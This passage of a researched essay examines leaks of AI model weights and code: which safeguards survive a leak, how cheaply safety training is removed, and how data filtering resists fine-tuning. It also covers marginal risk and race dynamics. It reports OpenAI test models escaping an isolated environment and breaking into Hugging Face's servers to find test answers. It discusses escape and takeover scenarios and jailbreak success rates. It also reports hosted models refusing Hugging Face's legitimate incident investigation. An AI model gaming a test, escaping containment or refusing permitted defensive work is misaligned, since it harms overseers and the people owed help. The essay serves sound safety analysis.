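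The companies' positions help explain their reactions. Mistral gave away some of its models, the one that leaked was old, and the leak showed many people how good its work was. Anlatan was a small company that sold access to the models that leaked. Meta was somewhere in between, since it did not sell LLaMA but had promised to control who received it.

### Leading models in 2025 and 2026

There appears to be no confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of a leading closed model's weights becoming public. Such a leak would be hard to miss, because people could find and download the files, and many would test them immediately, as they did with Miqu. A theft that the thief keeps secret is much harder to rule out.

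The closest known case is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. In October 2026, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks later found the intruders had taken passwords or access keys, datasets and "incomplete models" from a limited number of these accounts. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes the "incomplete models" as incomplete model weights.

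Investigators blamed a financially motivated criminal group, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). David adds that the group sells stolen access to language models. None of these accounts mentions anyone publishing the weights, and it is unclear whether the thieves could use them. A model missing a large part will not run properly, but an adapter stolen on its own would work once someone combined it with the public model the customer had trained it for.

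Anthropic also confirmed an intrusion that month. Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) reports the company's statement that the attacker had reached some sales, personnel and computing systems but no source code or weights. Таралеж's *Anthropic повече от месец е спряла обучението на нов модел*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's documents for investors show it paused the first stage of training for a new top-level model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against the theft of weights.

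According to ProtoThema, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-point scale developed by RAND, a US research organisation. At that level, the companies can probably withstand conventional cyberattacks but not spying by the most technically advanced states. A state that stole a model would have good reason not to publish it, since publication would reveal the theft and give rivals the same model.

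## Which safeguards are missing from a leaked copy?

A leaked copy of a model's weights keeps the safeguards that the model learned in training but loses nearly all the others. The developer cannot see who runs the copy, ban anyone from using it or fix its faults. People who have the weights can also cheaply undo those learned safeguards. A leak of code alone does not affect the safeguards on the developer's servers.

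### Where each safeguard sits

Developers build some safeguards into the weights, either by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by training the model to refuse certain requests. A copy of the weights keeps these safeguards. The new operator cannot simply switch them off, but can weaken or remove many of them with further training. Leaked training code contains only the procedure for training a model, and someone who uses it to train a new one can skip the safety stage.

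Start-up safeguards, including filters that run alongside the model, are usually part of the code. A leak of the weights alone doesn't include them, and anyone who obtains the code can switch them off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such filters as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that filters published with an open-weight model are still useful because they help prevent accidents, deter unskilled abusers and give other developers something to build on. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Someone who leaks a model's weights may not include any filters.

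No kind of leak includes the server-side safeguards, or the hidden marks that a hosted service can add to identify text or pictures as AI-generated. A service's filters are separate from the model. For a July 2026 test of the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, for example, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*. A leaked copy of a model would run without such filters from the start. If only a harness leaks, anyone who connects it to the owner's hosted model still has to get past the filters.

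Release safeguards are checks on a system, so a leaked copy contains only the fixes that those checks led to. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access through a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If someone had leaked the weights during the first stage, the public would have had the model before Z.AI knew the results of those evaluations.

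A closed model that leaks after its release has passed its tests, but those tests may not have been strict enough. Tse and colleagues argue that a company can tolerate more dangerous abilities in a model it hosts, because restricted access reduces the risk, and that an open-weight model needs a wider margin of safety. The developer of a closed model applies the looser standard, and a leak then removes the controls that justified it. Few developers check what a model can do after someone has tampered with it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

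A company can patch or withdraw a hosted model after release. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have withdrawn and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The owner of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and hope that users adopt it. The owner of a leaked closed model would be unlikely to do that, because it would mean giving away a second set of weights.

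| Safeguard | Does it travel with leaked code? | Does it travel with leaked weights? | Can the new operator leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in training | No | Yes | Not with a setting, but further training can remove much of it |
| Loaded at start-up | Often | No | Yes |
| Run on the developer's servers | No | No | It is already absent, unless the operator uses the developer's hosted model |
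| Checks before release | Only as repairs to the code | Only as repairs to the weights | A leak before the checks skips them |
| Patches, monitoring and withdrawal after release | No | No | Yes, the operator decides whether to install a patch |

### One system copied at three moments

A company might finish a model's main training in March, its safety training in May and its release tests in June. It might then release the model to customers in July and correct a newly discovered fault in August.

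Someone who copies the weights before fine-tuning gets a model that has learned a great deal about chemistry, programming and the other subjects in its training data, but has not learned to refuse requests. Like the original LLaMA, it continues text instead of answering questions, so it is awkward to use until somebody fine-tunes it. Its only safeguard is any filtering the company did to remove dangerous material from the training data.

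A copy from May answers questions and refuses dangerous requests, though nobody has checked how reliably. If the June tests show that the model refuses to write malicious software when asked in English but does so when asked in Finnish, the company can train it again to close the gap. The May copy would still have the gap, and the people running it wouldn't know. The tests might also show that the model is too dangerous to release, but the May copy would already be public.

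A copy from July includes the June repair but lacks the August correction, the monitoring and the account bans. The company cannot withdraw the copy.

The July copy is much safer than the March one for a careful user, but the difference is small for someone who intends harm, because that person can undo the safety training in the later copies. If the leak happens in July, the company can also tell governments and security teams what the model is able to do, whereas in March it would have to find out while strangers were already using the model. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised a related worry about safeguards that developers can add only late in a system's development.

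### An unsafe system taken out of a laboratory

Some systems never get safety training because nobody plans to release them. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a scenario in which researchers keep an unsafe system safely in a dedicated laboratory for testing, with no intention of using it elsewhere. Hackers, "abolitionists" or machine-rights campaigners then help it escape, either to serve their own goals or because they believe that all intelligent beings should be free.

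In this case, the laboratory is the main safeguard. The researchers may have had no reason to teach the system to refuse anything, and may even have made it unsafe on purpose to study it. A leaked copy would therefore resemble the March copy in the example above, except that no safer version was going to follow.

Yampolskiy gave the case only a few lines and no real example, and a system with a will to escape was speculation in 2015. OpenAI's test in July 2026 came closer to it than any example available to him. The company ran the two models in an isolated environment with their usual filters off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that connected the environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The Decoder reports that they were looking for the answers to their test.

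The incident confirms one part of Yampolskiy's case, because a leading developer kept a more powerful system than the public could use and ran it with fewer safeguards. An insider who copied such a system could publish a model that had not been through the usual release checks. The incident itself was not an unauthorised release, since nobody helped these models escape and the accounts do not suggest that their weights left OpenAI.

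### How many people remove safety training

Anyone with a model's weights and modest skills can undo its safety training for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to develop. Most people don't need to, because others have already published altered versions of popular models. Harmless changes can also weaken the training. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common datasets with nothing dangerous in them made a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

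*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In May, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted more than 6,000 under the most common of these tags, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found more than 8,000 by searching for the same tag.

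These figures count the altered models people have uploaded, and are weak evidence of how many people use them or what for. Many entries are probably the same model in different sizes and file formats. Some users want a model that does not refuse harmless requests for fiction or security research, but others plainly want to do harm. Casper and colleagues note that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

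The owners of nearly all these models presumably published the weights on purpose, but a leaked model would also attract the people who alter them, who already have the tools and experience. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an altered version. The developer of a leaked model should expect one too, probably within days if the model is popular.

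### Training that resists tampering

Several groups of researchers have tried to make safety training harder to undo. In one approach, safety training includes many rounds in which the developer simulates someone fine-tuning the model for harmful use, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. The aim is to ensure that an attacker would need a long and expensive training run to restore the harmful behaviour. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a well-known method of this kind, called TAR, in 2024.

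Researchers usually measure a safeguard's resistance to removal by the number of fine-tuning steps it withstands. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and the software adjusts the weights slightly. A safeguard that fails after 50 steps offers almost no protection, since 50 steps may take only minutes.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that two independent groups found that TAR did not withstand fine-tuning well and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. The method was also resource-intensive and delicate to use, and the paper leaves it out of its own comparison.

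Other methods have had the same problem. Casper and colleagues write that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that in outside tests, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. Since one step can use many examples, the gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. It can also arise without dishonesty, because inventors often trained a model against one narrow kind of attack, and a defence that stops one kind may fail when an attacker changes the data or the settings. *TamperBench* (February 2026), a set of tests covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, should make such claims easier to compare.

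The model has already learned the dangerous material by the time safety training begins. Unlearning methods try to remove it afterwards, but Tse and colleagues cite evidence that these methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of erasing it. The knowledge is still in the weights, and an attacker only has to make it accessible again.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Users cannot extract a fact from a model that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested how far this can protect a model whose weights are public. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on the full data, and the others on data from which the researchers had removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons.

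The filter first searched every document for terms on a list. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, so they stayed in the training data. The strict version of the filter removed the rest, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. In a milder version, a small classifier, a program trained to sort text, checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

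The researchers then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a second version that never presented the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on tests of general ability did not fall.

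To imitate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden topic. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid it, but taught the filtered models nothing about the forbidden topic.

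Running ten thousand steps is cheap. The four attacks in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) took about 17 hours in total on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which is 8.5 per attack. The paper rounds this up to ten and assumes a price of $5 per chip-hour. On that basis, someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filter for about $50.

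O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that the data would be the real obstacle. Their research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data would require rarer expertise. This argument is plausible for an amateur but less reassuring against a state or a well-funded group with its own scientists. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much effort it would take to make a dangerous dataset.

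An operator can also give a filtered model the missing information when asking a question. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. But experts search better than beginners, and Casper and colleagues note that nobody has properly tested whether a model with expert knowledge also makes better use of what it finds than one without it.

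Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge, such as the rare facts a model needs to help with a biological weapon. It seems to work much less well for conduct, such as insulting people or going along with a bad request, because this requires no rare facts. Computer security is harder still, because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge, and a model without it would be useless to both. Results also depend on how the developer filters. According to Casper and colleagues, one version of filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

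### Results from 2026

If a document about farming contains two sentences on a dangerous virus, removing it from the training data also removes the harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

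Token filtering worked better in larger models. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model handled medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was far less effective, equivalent to cutting the training computation to about 1/30. Reversing the token filter took about 13 times as much text as reversing a leading unlearning method. The filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, although it knew almost nothing about medicine.

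Maiwald and colleagues got a less encouraging result with protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of human language. Biologists use these models to predict what a change to a protein will do, and developers typically publish the weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities largely intact. The effect again grew with model size.

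Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took between 12 and 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost between $47 and $79. Most of the missing data is publicly available. The researchers conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard for such models, and suggest controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data. They caution that their tests measured skill with viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm.

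The cost of recovery rose roughly in proportion to model size between 650 million and 3 billion weights, so filtering might protect a very large model better. If that trend continued, recovery would cost about $16,000 to $26,000 for a model with a trillion weights. This estimate is crude because it extrapolates to a model more than 300 times larger and of a different kind. But even ten times that amount would be small for a company or a government, given that a leading model costs billions to develop.

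The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, also describes filtering as promising, especially for broad fields of knowledge. It lists high costs, sorting errors and damage to data quality as obstacles at the scale of the largest models. For now, filtering makes a leaked model less useful to people without money, data or skill, and only delays everyone else.

Filtering training data also removes knowledge that the owner may want the model to have. A company that hosts its model may want to offer advanced biology to trusted scientists, and can rely on server-side safeguards to keep others from using it. It therefore has less reason to filter than a company that plans to publish its weights. Maiwald and colleagues mention a possible compromise, in which the developer confines the dangerous knowledge to one part of the model during training. The company could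 then give trusted users the full model and everyone else a version without that part. Researchers have tried this only with small models, and it would not help if the full version leaked. Encryption and hardware locks are instead meant to stop an unauthorised copy from running at all.

### Safeguards that block defenders

Safeguards sometimes obstruct people with good intentions. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security staff did not yet know who was behind the attack. They wanted AI models to help reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models on commercial services. The work meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator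 from an attacker.

Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, which it ran on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The stolen passwords and other sensitive data in the log never left the company.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the incident had strengthened his belief in open-weight models for defence. The Decoder reports his view that a company under attack needs tools close to the best available within hours or even minutes, and has no time to apply for special access. Hugging Face has an interest in this argument, since its business depends on people sharing models. But its account of the blocked requests is specific, and the attackers were working without the filters that delayed the defenders.

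The case is mainly evidence that safeguards on hosted services can be poorly targeted. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on such models. As far as its account shows, it used the published GLM-5.2 and did not need a version with the safety training removed. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved users access for security work. The programme keeps the filters in place for everyone else, but it only helps organisations that have joined before an attack begins. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and check it before they need it.

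## How much danger does a leak add?

The danger a leak adds, which researchers call its marginal risk, is the difference between what people can do afterwards and what they could have done anyway. A leaked model that writes convincing fraudulent emails adds very little if free models already write them just as well. The marginal risk is usually small for a leaked harness or an ordinary model. It can be large for a model well ahead of anything public, but mainly during the months before open-weight models catch up.

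*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a six-step test for models whose owners publish the weights. The test also works for leaks. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and how, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain.

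How much danger a leak adds depends on the threat. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little to the danger of attackers finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged the added danger considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could use a model fine-tuned to depict a particular person and there was no good defence. Of seven earlier studies of misuse, six left out part of the analysis needed to show that the models added risk. This kind of analysis does not weigh benefits against risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

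If the owner already sells access to a model, criminals can pay for it and try to get round the safeguards. A fair comparison therefore measures a leak against what attackers can already do through the hosted service, and some services have much better safeguards than others. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards of the open-weight GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in that result, but if it is right, criminals would gain more from a leaked Claude than from a leaked model whose safeguards were already weak.

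### A harness, an ordinary model and a leading model

A leaked harness adds little to what attackers can do, because they can already connect a free open-source harness to an open-weight model. People who use the tool face some extra danger if attackers find flaws in its leaked code. The harness could matter more if the model it was built for leaked as well. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, points out that a leading model needs complex tools and infrastructure, and thinks Anthropic very likely innovated in these areas for Mythos.

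A leaked model that is no better than published ones also adds little danger. Criminals can already download similar models with the safety training removed and run them cheaply. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, compared the cost of long simulated attacks on computer networks. One attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

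An average model can still be unusually good at one dangerous task, or small enough to run on a laptop when other models of similar ability are not. An analyst who compares only general test scores would miss either difference.

Leaking a model well ahead of the published ones gives the public capabilities it didn't already have. Tse and colleagues say that developers should reserve the most intensive testing, outside audits and later monitoring for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models. A leak can release such a model without any of these measures.

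### How much time a leak gains

A leak mostly changes when the public gets a given level of ability, because open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only a few months. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, gives the common estimate of three to six months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap for early 2026 at four months in *Open-weight models*.

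The newest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is at the short end of the range. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI had measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

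Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 April and starts selling it on 1 June, and an equally good open-weight model appears on 1 October.

| Date of the leak | How much sooner the public gets such a model |
|---|---|
| 1 April, before release | 6 months |
| 1 June, on the day of release | 4 months |
| 1 August | 2 months |
| 1 November | No sooner |

Published estimates of the gap between closed and open models count from the day a closed model is released to customers. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a leak from inside a laboratory could save its recipients more time than these estimates suggest.

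Lambert applied this reasoning to Mythos in autumn 2026. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought they would just speed up existing trends. When he wrote this, GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos in this respect, had been public for over a month with little visible harm.

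A wave of announcements about critical flaws in widely used software followed, and people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He also conceded that "fine" was too mild a word for the expensive and turbulent changes the software industry faced. The announcements are ambiguous evidence, because defenders also find flaws and announce them to get them repaired.

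### What defenders do with the time

A few months can matter a great deal if defenders use them well. AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected defenders in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Anthropic judged that a comparable open-weight model had arrived.

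Suppose that important software contains 10,000 flaws that a new model can find, and that defenders repair 2,000 a month for five months. If the model leaks on the first day, attackers can look for 10,000 unrepaired flaws in the first month, 8,000 in the second, and so on down to 2,000 in the fifth. Counting each flaw once for every month it stays open, the total is 30,000 months of exposure. If the model leaks after three months, the total is 6,000. The first leak comes five months before the open-weight model and the second comes two months before it, so a lead 2.5 times as long causes five times the exposure.

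Defenders cannot repair every flaw quickly, and a published repair does not protect users until they install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that an attacker with an open-weight model can learn about a flaw from a published repair and exploit it before users receive the update. Defenders therefore need time to distribute repairs as well as to write them.

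An unfinished copy may also need fine-tuning before it is useful. If that took two months in the example of the 1 June leak, the public would gain two months of early access instead of four.

The gain could be larger if developers of open-weight models built on the leaked one and stayed closer to the leaders afterwards. The average gap may also understate the lead of an exceptional model. AISI cautioned that its measurements did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

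It also matters whether society can recover from the harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* contrasts criminal hacking, which may cost billions of dollars but gives people a chance to respond, with a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which might give no warning before it was too late. A leak four months early would add roughly four months of damage in the case of hacking, whereas in the case of an irreversible catastrophe, people would lose four months in which they might have learned to prevent it.

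### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could alter the model enough to reach the level of danger it calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models.

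In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) altered OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to represent what a skilled attacker with a large budget might achieve. They compared the altered versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High capability threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

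| Altered gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest; about equal on average in outside tests | No better on any test |
| Open-weight models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |

In the outside tests, which OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. In simulated attacks on computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, and their results contributed to the decision to publish.

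OpenAI's study of gpt-oss could be wrong in either direction. The researchers did not alter the competing models as they had altered gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But a determined attacker with better data or tools might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. Most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work, some results were noisy, and OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release.

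Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. Less than a year later, AISI found that GLM-5.2 could get about a third of the way through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases in danger can add up to a large one. If each of five new models scores four points higher than the best public model before it, every release looks minor, but together they add 20 points. A leaked model also raises the baseline, so the next release looks less dangerous by comparison. The researchers therefore recommend assessing a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal risk.

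### Bostrom's argument about shared code

Leaked source code could also do harm by changing how the leading laboratories compete. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers what would happen if developers routinely shared their code and scientific ideas as they approached superintelligent AI. His main worry rests on five premises.

1. If every developer has the same algorithms and source code, the main differences left between them are computing power and data.
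2. More developers can then build systems close to the best, and the leader's advantage shrinks.
3. Making a very advanced system safe may require extra work after the rest is finished, or may make the system slower or less capable.
4. A leader with a small advantage may lose it by pausing for that work or by accepting a slower system.
5. The more rivals there are, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it becomes for all of them to agree to wait.

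Bostrom gives the example of safety work that takes six months once everything else is ready. A developer with an eight-month lead could do the work and still finish first. If a leak cut the lead to three months, the same work would leave the developer three months behind.

The third premise is the hardest to check in advance. If developers could do most of the safety work along the way, or if safety work made their systems more useful, a small lead would matter less. The second premise depends on who can use the code, since a leak to people without computing power does not bring a new competitor into the race.

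Bostrom was writing about continuous sharing, whereas a leak happens once and the leading developer goes on improving its system. He also thought that sharing does less harm in the early stages, because most of the information would spread anyway before the final stage. By that reasoning, leaking an old training program is much less dangerous than leaking a new algorithmic insight that gives a laboratory its lead at a critical time.

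A leak is worse than deliberate sharing in one respect, because it gives rivals the code without any commitment to share the benefits of AI. Bostrom hoped that a firm commitment of this kind would give rivals less reason to hurry and make cooperation easier. Laboratories that build on the leaked code may also copy its safety flaws.

If the weights leak as well, the gap narrows more quickly, but only up to the level of the leaked model.

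### The race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a similar worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

The result also depends on enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely. At 0, the team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at 1, it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

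Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by *d*, enmity is *e*, and the leader chooses safety level *s*. The rival can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival gains by choosing a level low enough to win if *s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The highest safety level at which the leader can stay in front is therefore *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

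Now suppose that a leak halves the leader's advantage, from 0.6 to 0.3.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster before the leak | Chance of disaster after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 70% |

The leak greatly affects the danger when teams are bitter enemies, but has no effect when they mind losing only a little. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that additional teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's abilities. A leak could both add competitors and reveal the leader's progress.

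The model does not show how much a real leak would narrow a lead. The numbers in the table are invented, and the leak was added as an assumption because the original model does not include one. The model also assumes that the first team to finish takes everything, that safety always slows a team down, and that only the winner's choices can cause a disaster. If those assumptions hold, it supports Bostrom's argument about the direction of the effect, but it does not provide an estimate of its size.

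There is some evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but also a growing risk. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all encouraged unsafe choices. A taste for risk alone did not explain them. A company's board might be more careful than the participants, or under much greater pressure.

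### Computing power still limits competition

Leaked code does not come with the computers needed to use it. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million chip-hours, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate would cost around $6 million at 2024 rental rates. Leading models now cost far more to train. Kapoor and colleagues expect open-weight models to increase competition among companies that build products on them, but not in the highly concentrated markets for chips and computing.

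Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that people cannot properly judge the danger of making Mythos's weights public without knowing what it takes to build and deploy a model of that scale.

This argument is a good reply to the fear that a leak would produce hundreds of new competitors. It is weaker against Bostrom's main worry, because the leader's closest rivals already have large data centres. A leaked insight could let the second-placed laboratory catch up with the first even if no one else could use it. High training costs also offer little protection against the misuse of leaked weights.

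### Defence and outside scrutiny

Wider access also helps people who defend computers. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders abilities that would otherwise belong to a few well-funded organisations. The company later used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in after hosted services had blocked its requests. Perrigo reports that dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia then formed an alliance to develop open-source security tools. Nvidia argued that defenders respond more slowly when they cannot run advanced AI on their own computers. Hugging Face and Nvidia both benefit commercially when more people run their own models.

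Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, but Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI called this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Leaks help defenders less than deliberate releases do. A hospital or bank can lawfully run a published model, but its lawyers would probably forbid it to use stolen weights, which criminals would use anyway. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added danger from hacking to be low, but they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. If a leading model leaks while only selected defenders have it, attackers get the same tool.

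Outside scrutiny can make AI safer too. Bostrom points out that developers can deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on what it can do. Independent experts might notice dangers the developers missed. Outsiders who have the weights can study a model closely, although they may still know nothing about its training data or how people use it.

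Developers can involve outside experts without releasing the source code to everyone. Bostrom favours partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans and goals.

### Secrecy and the concentration of power

If only a few companies control the best models, they also decide who may use them and for what. Kapoor and colleagues see a benefit in letting more people decide what a model may do. They also see a benefit in having a greater variety of models, because when many products are built on the same model, one flaw can affect them all. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, from the Stimson Center, a US think tank, calls the restrictions on Mythos excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that an AI race can increase secrecy and so make public debate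 about the risks harder.

Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But he thinks its overall political effect probably lowers humanity's chances of survival, because a world with many powerful AI developers may be unable to coordinate against new dangers. That judgement depends heavily on whether a dominant group would use its position to prevent catastrophes or to serve itself.

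A leak may not spread power very widely. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the code, influence depends more on who owns computing power, which favours governments and companies that are already rich. He makes an exception for cases where computing power is plentiful and only one final idea is missing, because a small group could then supply that idea. Many more people could use leaked weights than leaked training code, but the leaked copy would fall behind as the owner developed better models.

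## Can unauthorised release be justified?

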